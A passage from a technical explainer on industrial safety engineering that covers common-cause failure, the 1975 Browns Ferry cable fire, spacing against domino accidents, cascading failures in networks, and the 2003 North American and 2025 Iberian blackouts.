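| Three valves | 5% | 0.050% |

A third identical valve barely helps because, in this model, whatever disables the first two also disables the third. Halving the shared causes of failure helps much more. Buying the second valve from another maker, giving it a separate air supply or testing it on a different day may be a better use of money than adding a third valve.

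β is the weak point of the calculation because it rests largely on engineering judgement. IEC 61508, the parent standard of IEC 61511, has a checklist that scores features such as physical separation, different designs and staff training, and converts the score into a β of between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. β is also an average, so it can hide the worst case. If the cables of two systems run side by side, a fire at that spot will probably disable both, however rarely they fail together for other reasons.

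### How one fire disabled both sets of cables at Browns Ferry

Browns Ferry's Units 1 and 2 each had two divisions of safety equipment, and either division was supposed to be enough to keep its reactor safe. The two units shared a control room and a cable spreading room beneath it. From the spreading room, the cables passed through a wall into the Unit 1 reactor building.

On 22 March 1975 a worker was checking that wall for air leaks with a lit candle when the flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal around the cables, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The plant kept a pressure difference between the two sides, so a draught drew the flame into the hole. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, quotes a worker's account from the official reports, in which he tried to knock the fire out with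 a flashlight and then smother it with rags. The discharge from a carbon dioxide extinguisher blew through the hole without putting the fire out, and two dry chemical extinguishers also failed. By then the fire had spread to the reactor building.

Little burned in the spreading room, which had a carbon dioxide system. On the other side, the fire burned through an area of roughly 12 by 6 metres packed with cables. The NRC counted 1,611 cables as damaged or presumed damaged. As the insulation burned away, bare conductors touched one another and their metal trays, and valves, pumps and blowers lost their control power. Engineers also worried about "hot shorts", in which a live wire touches another and energises equipment that should be off. The NRC would not assume that the breakers had protected every circuit from this, so TVA had to test the equipment. By February 1976, TVA had found no electrical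 damage beyond the cables.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that control room panel lights gave false indications while circuits in both divisions failed. All of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems stopped working, along with most of Unit 2's. Yet the NRC's *Fire Protection Program for Nuclear Power Plants* describes the fire as not particularly large or serious. It did so much harm because of where it burned. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, concludes that one common cause can defeat several barriers at once.

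### How the operators kept the core cool

The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* describes the sequence of events at Unit 1. The fire began at about 12:20 pm, and about 20 minutes later the emergency cooling controls began to behave strangely. Operators shut the reactor down at 12:51, which was easy because the control rods go in when they lose power. But the fuel still gave off heat, and three minutes after the shutdown the electrical boards that supplied much of the cooling equipment failed.

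At about 1 pm the main steam isolation valves closed and could not be reopened. Steam could no longer reach the condenser, so pressure built up until relief valves released steam into a large pool of water. The fire had also affected both main emergency systems for pumping in water at high pressure. At 1:20 the operators opened relief valves by remote control, which lowered the pressure enough for a condensate booster pump, part of the ordinary steam cycle, to push water into the reactor.

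The water normally stood 5.08 metres above the fuel. It dropped to 1.22 metres according to the NRC, or to an estimated 18 inches (0.46 metres) according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*. The fuel stayed covered in both accounts.

At 6 pm the relief valves lost their supply of control air and closed. Pressure rose again until the booster pump could no longer push water in, which left only the pumps that serve the control rods. The operators regained control of the relief valves at 9:50 pm. Normal shutdown cooling returned the next morning, at 4:30 or 9:10 (the NRC file gives both times).

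The NRC maintained that adequate cooling was available throughout. It listed several methods that the operators never needed, including one that required a short piece of pipe stored nearby. That describes the outcome fairly, but the core stayed cool because the plant had a variety of other pumps and people who found a way to use them, not because the two divisions were separated.

The Browns Ferry fire lasted almost six and a half hours. Staff feared that water would short out the backup safety systems. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) concludes that using water early would have significantly reduced both the damage and the difficulty of shutting down safely.

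### The separation rules that followed

Standards for separating redundant circuits existed by 1974, but TVA had received its construction permit in 1966. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, a review for the NRC, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) cautioned that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it. But some of it had been, as the Union of Concerned Scientists shows by reproducing a record in which government inspectors expressed concern, before the fire, that the plant's cabling fell short of good industry practice.

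The NRC issued guidelines in 1976 and binding rules in November 1980. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix R to Part 50*, one set of the equipment that brings a reactor to hot shutdown must remain free of fire damage. Where both sets share a fire area outside the containment, the owner can choose between

- a barrier between them with a three-hour fire rating,
- more than 20 feet (6.1 metres) of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression, or
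- a one-hour enclosure around one set, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

The rule also covers ordinary circuits if a hot short in one could make safety equipment malfunction. If an area cannot meet these conditions, the plant needs another means of shutdown whose circuits do not pass through that area.

Many owners objected that NRC staff had already approved the protection they had installed, and that changing it would be costly. The NRC (1980) accepted these objections for most of the new requirements but still imposed the separation rule on existing plants. Its staff had earlier accepted fire-retardant coatings without a minimum distance between cables, but they changed their minds after tests, and coatings no longer counted as barriers.

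*Investigation of Twenty-Foot Separation Distance as a Fire Protection Method* (Cline, von Riesemann and Chavez, 1983) reports six full-scale fire tests of that distance. Cables that had not passed the industry's qualification tests short-circuited 20 feet away in every arrangement, even when protected by a coating or a ceramic blanket. Qualified cables short-circuited only when unprotected. So 20 feet isn't enough by itself, which supports the rule's requirement for automatic suppression as well.

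Compliance has been uneven and partly negotiated. A later TVA report on Browns Ferry found cables still so close together that one fire could have disabled both the high-pressure injection system and the system that lowers the pressure so that other pumps can take over. The NRC has also granted many exemptions where 20 feet of separation was impractical and the owner could protect one set in another way. According to the NRC's *Deterministic Fire Protection*, no fire has challenged safe shutdown since the rules took effect. Plants also gained better detection, suppression and training, so the record can't be credited to separation alone.

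### When disconnecting a unit does harm

Isolation is safe only if the rest of the plant can do without the equipment beyond the valve. The steam isolation valves at Browns Ferry are designed to fail closed, which is right when the reactor is losing water through a broken steam pipe. When they closed during the fire, they cut the reactor off from its condenser and stopped the steam that drove the feedwater pump. The reactor survived because there was another place to send its heat.

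The example plant has a similar weakness. If the operators isolate the column because of a leak, the reactor has nowhere to send its product once the tank is full. A reactor that relies on that flow to carry heat away will then overheat unless it has its own cooling. Before designers let a unit be cut off, they have to identify the functions it can't do without and provide them on its side of the valve. They also choose whether each valve fails open or closed. A fuel valve should usually close when it loses power, while a valve on emergency cooling water should usually open.

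Adding a second isolation valve in series makes it more likely that a flow will stop when it should, but it also makes an unwanted closure more likely. If each valve closes by mistake once in 20 years, the pair interrupts the flow about once in ten years. When TVA reviewed its fire-water system after the fire, it removed one isolation valve because an unwanted closure could have cut the pumps off from the whole yard, and other valves could do its job. It arranged for a second valve in series at a storage tank, where the danger was that a valve would stay open and let the pressure drop.

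Laying the pipe in a loop eases the conflict, because water can reach most points from either direction. Appendix R requires valves around the fire main's loop so a crew can close off one portion for repair without losing the whole supply.

Full separation would also have removed one of the options that operators at Browns Ferry had but didn't use. A pipe joined the cooling systems of Units 1 and 2, and operators could have opened valves by hand to let two of Unit 2's pumps serve Unit 1. Such a connection can stay shut in normal operation to keep faults from spreading, but it helps only if someone can reach the valves in time and the second unit can spare the pumps.

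## How far apart must hazardous units stand?

Distance between units protects them without a detector, power supply or moving part, and nobody can leave it open by mistake. But it uses up land, so to decide how much distance is enough, designers have to work out what a fire or explosion in one unit would do to the next.

In a domino accident, the physical effects of a primary event damage at least one other unit and cause secondary accidents, and the overall result is worse than the first event alone. *Domino effects in chemical factories and clusters* (Swuste, Van Nunen and colleagues, 2021) describes this definition. Specialists call the physical effect an escalation vector. It can be heat from a fire, flying fragments or overpressure, which is the sudden rise in air pressure in a blast wave. Toxic gas usually isn't counted because it doesn't break equipment, although it can drive away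 the people who run it.

In the example plant, liquid leaking from the tank might catch fire and heat the column until its wall splits. The tank fire would be the primary event, the heat would be the escalation vector, and the resulting fire at the column would be the secondary event.

### What a vessel can withstand

*Safety and Security of Domino Effects in the Process Industry* (Chen, Reniers and Yang, 2022) reproduces a widely used set of thresholds below which a second accident is unlikely. Heat is in kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²), and strong sunlight delivers about 1 kW/m². An atmospheric tank stores liquid at roughly the pressure of the surrounding air and usually has thin walls.

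| | Atmospheric tank | Pressurised vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heat from a fire | 15 kW/m² | 45 kW/m² |
| Suggested gap from the flames | 50 m | 25 m |
| Heat from a fireball | 100 kW/m² | Second accident unlikely |
| Blast overpressure | 22 kPa | 20 kPa |

An atmospheric tank can take far more heat from a fireball than from a steady fire because a fireball lasts only seconds. A pressurised vessel tolerates more steady heat than an atmospheric tank does, partly because its walls are thicker.

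The stronger vessel has the slightly lower blast threshold because the thresholds mark the damage that would start another accident, and even a small crack in a pressurised vessel can release a powerful jet of gas. The contents matter for the same reason. A tall column has a blast threshold of 31 kPa if it holds something flammable, but 20 kPa if it holds something toxic.

Chen and colleagues report that recommended thresholds and distances vary by more than a factor of ten among European Union countries, so the figures in the table are less settled than they appear.

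### How heat falls with distance

The simplest calculation treats a fire as a single point that radiates equally in all directions. At distance *d*, the radiated power *P* has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², so the heat reaching each square metre is

*q* = *P* ÷ (4π*d*²).

For a fire that radiates 150 megawatts (MW), and ignoring absorption by the air, the results are as follows.

| Distance from the fire's centre | Heat received |
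|---|---|
| 16 m | 45 kW/m² |
| 28 m | 15 kW/m² |
| 56 m | 3.75 kW/m² |

Doubling the distance cuts the heat to a quarter, so an atmospheric tank that is at its threshold 28 metres away is well below it at 56 metres.

The formula treats the fire as a point, but a real fire has width. If about 15% of its heat leaves as radiation, a fire radiating 150 MW corresponds to a pool of burning petrol about 23 metres across. A tank 28 metres from the pool's centre is then only about 17 metres from its edge, and a vessel at 16 metres is less than 5 metres from the flames, where the formula is no longer reliable. Wind also tilts flames towards whatever stands downwind. The 50-metre gap in the table of thresholds is about three times the calculated 17 metres, presumably because one figure has to cover larger fires as well.

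### The time that distance buys

Steel keeps most of its strength up to about 400°C but only about half of it at 600°C. A steel wall 10 millimetres thick needs about 39 kilojoules per square metre to warm by one degree. If it absorbs all of the 15 kW/m² that arrives at 28 metres, it warms by about 23°C a minute at first. At 56 metres it warms by less than 6°C a minute.

The wall also radiates more heat as it gets hotter, until it loses as much as it receives. If it loses heat only from the side facing the fire, its temperature levels off near 450°C at 28 metres and near 250°C at 56 metres. The nearer tank may weaken if the fire lasts, but the farther one may never get hot enough to fail. Liquid against the inside of the wall would keep both tanks cooler.

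The fire may also burn out first. In a pool 23 metres across, 30 m³ of petrol burns for about 16 minutes and 180 m³ for more than an hour and a half.

Crews can cool a tank exposed to fire by spraying it with water. Hemmatian, Planas-Cuchi and Casal, in *Fire as a primary event of accident domino sequences*, cite an industry guideline of 5 litres a minute for each square metre exposed to radiant heat. Water at that rate can remove 15 kW/m² of heat while warming by only 43°C. A vessel in the path of a jet of burning gas needs up to five times as much water, and the jet may blow the water film off the metal.

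Once flames touch a vessel, it is very hard to predict how long the vessel will last. In tests with burning pools, the dry wall of an engulfed vessel heated by 1.3 to 5.8°C a second. A vessel of liquefied gas may then burst and its contents boil almost instantly, causing a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE). Hemmatian and colleagues report that the first BLEVEs at a gas depot in Mexico City in 1984 came 70 seconds after jets of burning gas appeared. A road tanker in Spain lasted about 70 minutes in 2011. Firefighters once believed they had 25 to 30 minutes before a vessel in flames could explode, and many died because of this belief.

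Insulation can help even when a tank is surrounded by fire. In full-scale tests of propane rail tank cars in pools of burning fuel, an unprotected car exploded after 24 minutes, while one with a 3-millimetre coat of heat-resistant paint exploded after 93 minutes. The painted car was also less full, so the paint may not account for the whole difference.

Some risk models build the emergency response into the chance of failure. One that Chen and colleagues describe uses 5 minutes as the minimum time to start an on-site response and 20 minutes to start reducing the damage. A vessel that would fail in 5 minutes should therefore have a 90% chance of failing, and one that would last 20 minutes a 10% chance. (Their text prints the two percentages the other way round, which would make the longer-lasting vessel more likely to fail.)

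### Blast, fragments and drifting vapour

A blast wave does its damage in a fraction of a second, so nobody can cool the target or shut it down. The distance at which the pressure drops to a vessel's threshold grows with the cube root of the explosion's energy. For a vapour cloud and an atmospheric tank, one method in the thresholds that Chen and colleagues reproduce gives

*d* = 1.75 × (*E* ÷ *p*)^(1/3),

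where *E* is the energy in joules and *p* is normal air pressure, about 101,000 pascals. A cubic metre of fuel vapour and air, mixed in the right proportions, releases about 3.5 million joules. If 1,000 m³ of the mixture explodes strongly, the distance is 57 metres. With 8,000 m³ it is 114 metres. The hard part is deciding how much of a cloud will explode and how violently, because pipework and other obstacles can turn a slow burn into a strong blast.

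Heat weakens smoothly with distance, but a heavy steel fragment can pass over the nearest tanks and puncture one much farther away. To estimate the risk, engineers multiply the frequency of the explosion by the chances that it throws a fragment, that the fragment hits a particular vessel, and that the hit breaks it. Distance mainly reduces the chance of a hit, which is below 5% at 300 metres according to the thresholds that Chen and colleagues reproduce.

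*Escalation Scenarios Triggered by Thermal Explosions in Batch and Semi-Batch Reactors* (Casson Moreno, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2002 explosion at Freeport, Texas, that threw a 134-kilogram part of a tank car about 500 metres and damaged two nearby storage tanks, which released fuming sulphuric acid. At Himeji, Japan, in 2012, fragments and hot polymer travelled only about 70 metres, but the explosion damaged five neighbouring tanks and their contents caught fire.

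Vapour heavier than air can drift across the gap between a hazardous unit and its surroundings before it ignites. In 1966 liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) escaped at the Feyzin refinery in France and drifted from the storage area to a nearby road, where a passing car ignited it. According to Swuste and colleagues, the fire then reached the spherical storage tanks, and one exploded an hour and a half later. How far a cloud drifts depends on the leak, the wind and the slope of the ground, so no fixed distance is safe in all weather.

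### What the surveys of past accidents show

Three surveys of domino accidents have counted how often each kind of event came first. *Domino effect in chemical accidents* (Darbra, Palacios and Casal, 2010) covers cases from process plants, storage sites and the transport of hazardous materials. *Domino effect in process-industry accidents* (Abdolhamidzadeh, Abbasi and colleagues, 2011) covers major accidents in the process industry, including transport. *The significance of domino effect in chemical accidents* (Hemmatian, Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues, 2014) covers the same settings as the 2010 survey and includes only accidents after 1 January 1961.

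| Survey | Accidents | Period | Fire first | Explosion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darbra and colleagues, 2010 | 225 | 1961–2007 | 52% | 48% |
| Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues, 2011 | 224 | 1917–2009 | 43% | 57% |
| Hemmatian and colleagues, 2014 | 330 | 1961–2013 | 47% | 53% |

Hemmatian and colleagues explain the nearly equal shares of fires and explosions here by noting that fires are more common in industry as a whole, but explosions reach farther. In the largest survey, an explosion led to a fire in 142 of the 330 accidents, and a fire led to an explosion in 103. In another 52, one fire led to another. Only 48 of the 330 reached a third stage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Investigation and analysis of historical Domino effects statistic*, examined 318 accidents from 1951 to 2012 and also found that explosion followed by fire was the most common sequence, but it made up only 24.8%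 of cases.

About half of these accidents began with an explosion. A designer who spaces units only by radiated heat has not accounted for those accidents.

The surveys can't show how often distance stops an accident from spreading. They include only accidents that spread, so they leave out a tank fire that burned out without damaging the next unit. They also aren't independent, since Darbra, Casal and Abdolhamidzadeh all helped to write the 2014 survey. And they mix fixed plants with road and rail accidents, where nobody designed the spacing. Casson Moreno and colleagues add that poor accident reporting makes details hard to recover. They searched five accident databases and the web and found only 20 domino accidents that began with a runaway reaction, which heats itself faster than the plant can cool it.

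Differences in reporting may also distort where accidents appear to happen. About 76% of the accidents in the 2014 survey happened in developed countries, but only 58% of those since 2000 did. Some of that shift probably reflects where companies built new plants.

### Newer distances

Cetinyokus, Gecer and Cetinyokus (2025), in *Determination of safety distances for domino effects of process accidents*, look for distances that would prevent a domino accident, rather than distances that only show how far its effects reach. For steady fires, they propose heat radiation limits of 8 kW/m² for atmospheric tanks, treated as unprotected, and 35 kW/m² for pressurised vessels, treated as protected. They also propose a gap of 50 metres beyond the end of a jet flame for atmospheric tanks, and 500 metres for fragments.

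In the point-source example, lowering the threshold from 15 to 8 kW/m² increases the required distance to an atmospheric tank from 28 to 39 metres. This small increase allows for some error in the heat calculation. But Cetinyokus and colleagues acknowledge that their extra 50 metres is a cautious choice based on past accidents, not on a formula or simulation. Their claim that such distances would "definitely" prevent domino accidents is therefore too strong. The steel at Freeport landed about as far away as their fragment distance.

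A distance is also only as good as the list of accidents that the designer considered.

### What Buncefield did to the assumptions

Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. At about 5:40 am petrol began pouring from the top of the tank. Part of it evaporated as it fell, forming a cold, heavy cloud that was about 2 metres deep in many places and spread beyond the site boundary. At 6:01 the cloud exploded. Fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks and burned for days. The accident injured 43 people but killed nobody, largely because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring offices were almost empty.

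Planners setting safety zones around such depots had assumed that the worst credible accident was a large pool of burning fuel. The heat calculation would have been a reasonable guide for that accident. Based on the methods in use at the time, a vapour cloud over open ground would be expected to produce an overpressure of only about 2 to 5 kPa. Investigators first estimated from the damage that the overpressure had reached 70 to 100 kPa in car parks beside the depot, more than three times the threshold for an atmospheric tank. They later concluded that trees and undergrowth along a lane had probably accelerated the flame.

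Wider gaps between the tanks would have done little to protect any tank inside the cloud. The explosion also wrecked the firewater pump house, so the site lost the cooling that heat-based distances depend on. A working high-level switch would have stopped the overflow and prevented more damage than a few dozen extra metres between tanks. Afterwards, Britain's safety regulator widened the zones around similar depots and advised against almost any regularly occupied building close to the tanks.

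As at Buncefield, a petrol vapour cloud exploded at a fuel terminal in Jaipur, India, in 2009. Cetinyokus and colleagues list 13 deaths and more than 200 injuries.

### Land, pipes and neighbours

The land a fire makes unsuitable for other units grows with the square of the required distance. Under the point-source formula, heat exceeds a threshold *q* within a circle of area *P* ÷ 4*q*. For the 150 MW fire, this area is 2,500 m² at 15 kW/m² and about 4,700 m² at 8 kW/m². If two countries' thresholds differ by a factor of ten, the stricter one requires ten times the land.

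Wider gaps also need longer pipes. An extra 50 metres of pipe 150 millimetres wide holds nearly 0.9 m³ of liquid that could leak, and usually adds joints and supports to inspect. A longer pipe carrying waste heat from the reactor to the column also loses more heat. Designers can shorten the gap with a fire or blast wall, provided the wall suits the hazard.

Computer programs can search for a compromise. Chen and colleagues describe one that arranges units on a limited site to minimise the total chance of escalation from heat, blast and fragments. Its first version ignored differences in how likely units are to catch fire. Later versions accounted for consequences and construction costs, including pipes. Such a program can't account for a vapour cloud that is missing from its scenarios.

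Designers also have to consider where people will be, as the deaths in and around trailers at Texas City showed in 2005. Moving offices and control rooms farther from the hazard usually costs less than moving a reactor.

Companies generally have commercial reasons to build hazardous units close together. Gigola, in *Domino Accidents in the Process Industry*, observes that distances between equipment and between plants have shrunk for economic and land-use reasons, especially in industrialised countries. Companies in a chemical cluster can share pipelines, energy, raw materials and emergency services. Swuste and colleagues warn that this closeness and growing interdependence can raise the risk of major accidents. The risk varies between clusters, and a study of the industrial area at Ravenna in Italy found the risk from domino accidents within its plants negligible.

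A company can't easily move its neighbour's tanks as it can its own, so European law requires the owners of hazardous sites to exchange information about accidents that might spread between them. Swuste and colleagues point out that these rules cover domino accidents between establishments but not those within one. A safe distance can also be lost without any change to the plant if someone builds a road, a warehouse or houses next to it.

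## When does splitting a network stop a cascade?

Distance can keep a fire in one unit from reaching the next. But a plant or power grid has many connected parts, and how far a cascade spreads depends on how many further failures each failure causes.

### How failures multiply

Suppose each failure causes on average *m* more. The first failure causes *m*, those cause *m*² between them, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

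1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*).

This gives 2 failures at *m* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. Mathematicians call the model a branching process.

In the simplest case, *m* is the number of neighbours a unit has, multiplied by the chance that its failure brings down each one. With six neighbours and a 15% chance for each, *m* is 0.9. If barriers completely protect two of the six, *m* falls to 0.6 and the expected total number of failures falls from 10 to 2.5. The same reduction in *m* prevents far fewer failures in a plant that is already loosely coupled. Lowering *m* from 0.95 to 0.90 prevents ten failures on average, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 prevents about 0.2.

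A tank lowers *m* only if people use the time it gives them. If operators can prevent damage to the column in 40% of the cases where the reactor stops, the tank cuts the chance that failure spreads along that link by 40%. If they do nothing, the column still fails an hour later and *m* is unchanged.

When *m* is above 1, the cascade may never stop by itself. Suppose the number of new failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many components each have a small, independent chance of failing. At *m* = 1.2, a single failure then has a 31% chance of setting off unlimited growth. Lowering *m* to 0.9 reduces that chance to zero.

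The total number of failures varies widely around these averages. At *m* = 0.9, under the same assumption, 41% of first failures cause no others, yet the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. So a plant could have a run of harmless single failures and still be at risk of a very large cascade.

### Where the branching model breaks down

The formula assumes that every failed unit has a new set of healthy neighbours. In a small plant, two failed units often share a neighbour, and the formula can predict more failures than there are units, such as 20 at a site with 12. The model also leaves out common-cause failures, since it starts from a single fault.

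La (2017), in *Influence of Clustering on Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems*, examined what happens when neighbours are also connected to each other. Suppose A supports B and C, and B and C support each other. If A's failure brings down both, the link between B and C can't spread the failure any further. But if only B fails at first, C has lost two supports and is more likely to fail. La's numerical results suggest that the first effect is usually stronger, so clustering makes a cascade less likely. Some of the other models he reviews give the opposite result when each part has many links. His own approximation is for systems with thousands of parts, in which each failure affects only a few others, so it is of limited use for a plant with a dozen units.

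The most serious problem for power grids is that *m* changes as lines fail. Each failure adds load to the lines still working, which makes the next failure more likely.

### Links that share load

If a unit always fails when any one of its neighbours fails, links only do harm. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2015) show in *Towards an Algebra for Cascade Effects* that when such links work in both directions, a network's fragility depends on the size of its largest connected part. Splitting that part in two then reduces the worst loss without reducing reliability. But many real links also let healthy parts help a failing one.

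Suppose ten parallel power lines each carry 100 units of load and can carry up to 115. If one fails, the other nine take about 111 each and survive. If an operator has split the lines into two separate groups of five, the other four lines in the affected group must take 125 each and also fail, but the second group is unharmed.

If two lines fail in the joined system, the other eight have to carry 125 each, so all ten are lost. In the split system, the result depends on where the second failure occurs. Four of the nine remaining lines are in the group that has already failed, so there is a 44% chance of losing only that group and a 56% chance of losing both.

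The overall effect of splitting depends on how often lines fail. Suppose each line has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given period. The table also includes lines that can carry 126, just enough for a group of five to survive one failure.

| Arrangement | Capacity of each line | Chance of losing half | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten joined | 115 | None | 0.43% |
| Two groups of five | 115 | 9.3% | 0.24% |
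| Ten joined | 126 | None | 0.011% |
| Two groups of five | 126 | 0.20% | 0.0001% |

At a capacity of 115, splitting the lines nearly halves the chance of losing all the load but makes some loss of load about 22 times as likely. The average share of load lost rises from 0.43% to 4.9%. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if a total loss is far worse than two half losses, which may be the case if the second group supplies a reactor's cooling pumps.

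Splitting looks much better with more spare capacity. At a capacity of 126, it makes a total loss more than a hundred times less likely, although half losses still make the average loss higher than in the joined system. Separate groups need more spare capacity because they can't share it with each other. A group of five needs 25% to survive one failure, while a group of ten needs 11%.

Grid planners normally aim for a grid that can survive any single failure, as the ten joined lines do. The US energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards (FERC and NERC, 2012) investigated a cascade that began with the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in Arizona. The whole San Diego area lost power, affecting nearly 1.5 million customers. The investigation found that the system should have withstood the loss of that line, and that the loss wasn't the only cause of the cascade.

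### Networks that depend on each other

A power station may need a communications network for control, while that network needs electricity from the station. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models two random networks in which each node has one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

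A large random network whose nodes average four links each keeps a main connected part until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. Two such networks that depend fully on each other collapse when about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail. The collapse is also abrupt, with little warning just before it. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated the process with maps of Italy's power and internet networks, but they assumed that each internet server depended on the nearest power station and did not simulate electrical flows, backup batteries or operators.

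*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt et al., 2012) simulates cascades in random networks and in networks based on two real, connected power grids. Nodes in the model pass on their load when they have too much. Adding a few links between two separate networks reduced the largest cascades in each, because each could pass some of its excess to the other. Adding many more made large cascades more likely again, because each network then received more of the other's excess. The extra links also let the whole system hold more load. Load in the model moves by a simple rule, not by the laws that govern electric current, so the model's best number of links isn't a design figure for a real grid.

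The two models reach different conclusions because in the first, a link between networks only creates a dependency that can fail, while in the second it can also relieve an overload. Many connections in a plant do both, and an engineer deciding whether to cut one has to know which it mainly does.

Operators could also leave the networks connected and adjust the links once a cascade begins. Lin, Yağan and Joe-Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Coupling Strategy for Interdependent Network Systems Against Cascading Failures*, modelled two or more networks that carry the same kind of load, such as a metro and a bus system. When part of the metro closes, some of its passengers crowd onto the rest of the metro and others take buses. At each step, their method sets how much load moves between the networks to minimise the excess load in the next step.

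Lin and colleagues report a significant improvement over earlier work that kept these shares fixed, but they say their method performs about as well as the best fixed shares. Its main advantage is that nobody has to search many combinations for those shares in advance, and it adapts to different initial failures. Their analysis assumes that a failed line's load divides equally among the survivors in each network that receives it, and that failed parts stay failed. They tested other network layouts in simulation, but not equipment that takes time to respond or sensors that give wrong readings.

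### Shedding load and forming islands

When two of the ten joined lines have failed, the other eight can carry 920 units in total, but customers want 1,000. Disconnecting 8% of the demand quickly enough would keep the other 92% supplied. Engineers call this load shedding, and it works as a buffer by restoring slack.

Grids often shed load automatically when their frequency falls. Generators across an alternating-current grid turn in step, normally at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe. If demand exceeds generation, they slow down. The frequency at first falls at a rate of

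50 × *d* ÷ (2*H*) Hz per second,

where *d* is the shortfall as a share of the generators' total rated power, and *H* is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply that rated power. With a 10% shortfall and *H* = 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz a second. It reaches 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding in continental Europe begins, after 1.6 seconds. If *H* is 2 seconds, it gets there in 0.8 seconds. Stored rotation, or inertia, is therefore a temporal buffer, though a very small one compared with a tank.

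In deliberate islanding, operators or automatic relays divide a grid into parts that can each run alone. Each island must quickly match its generation to its demand, by shedding load if it has too little generation or by cutting the output of some generators if it has too much. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023), from the association of Europe's grid operators, examines which parts of the European grid could survive a split in 2030 and 2040. One test is whether the frequency stays between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. At the rate in the example, the frequency would fall from 50 to 47.5 Hz in four seconds.

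A chemical works with its own generators can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it uses 60 MW and generates 40 MW. If the public grid fails, the works must disconnect from it and shed at least 20 MW within seconds, or its own generators will slow down and trip too. That is too little time to choose what to shut off, so engineers have to rank the equipment in advance, keeping power on for cooling and control and giving up pumps that only maintain production.

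### The North American blackout of 2003

The official account of the cascade of 14 August 2003 is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). That afternoon, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, without its operators realising. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off, although none was overloaded. Their load moved to smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, many of which then failed.

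At 16:05:57 a backup relay switched off another major line, Sammis–Star. The relay was meant to detect distant short circuits, and it responded to high current and low voltage as if there were one, although the line had not touched a tree. Within about seven minutes the cascade had spread through much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. According to the investigators' *Interim Report* (2003), the affected area had 61,800 MW of demand and an estimated 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

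The task force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line switched off could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the demand in the area eventually affected. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load there, and its operators didn't shed any manually. The hour between the first line failure and the loss of Sammis–Star was a usable buffer, but without working alarms the operators didn't know they needed to act.

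Once the cascade accelerated, protective relays divided the grid along unplanned boundaries. Separation helped most of New England, which broke away from New York with roughly enough generation for its own demand and kept running. Part of western New York also survived, with power from large hydroelectric stations. But most of New York State and much of Ontario were left with too little generation, and automatic load shedding did not restore the balance before more generators tripped.

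Relays opened to protect individual lines and generators from damage, and most of them succeeded. But each line or generator that disconnected left the rest carrying more load, as in the ten-line example. A relay that opens under heavy load, and not only in a real short circuit, can therefore spread a fault instead of isolating it.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

In the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, failures spread because of high voltage, not overloaded lines. Local voltage depends strongly on reactive power, the energy that passes back and forth between a grid's electric and magnetic fields in every cycle. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, as can coils called shunt reactors.

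Two large oscillations passed through the European grid in the half-hour before the collapse. To damp them, Spanish operators reduced exports to France and connected the grid more tightly by switching in 11 more transmission lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes the result as better damping but worse overvoltage. Voltages were still within their operating range at that point, however, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation. The table combines the briefing's times with the account in Albustami and Taha's *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), and takes the time of the final collapse from an early estimate by ENTSO-E (2025).

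| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Output from large renewable plants in Spain falls by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada supplying 355 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
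| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system collapses |

Albustami and Taha explain how each step raised the voltage further. The renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated, whatever the local voltage, so when their output fell by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) less. The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr until they disconnected. The higher voltage then reached the trip settings of other plants.

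Just before that disconnection, the voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435. But many relays measured voltage inside a plant or its local network, where grid operators generally did not monitor it. ENTSO-E's investigators also found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or suit the grid's needs. Each disconnection protected the plant from high voltage but made the problem worse for the others.

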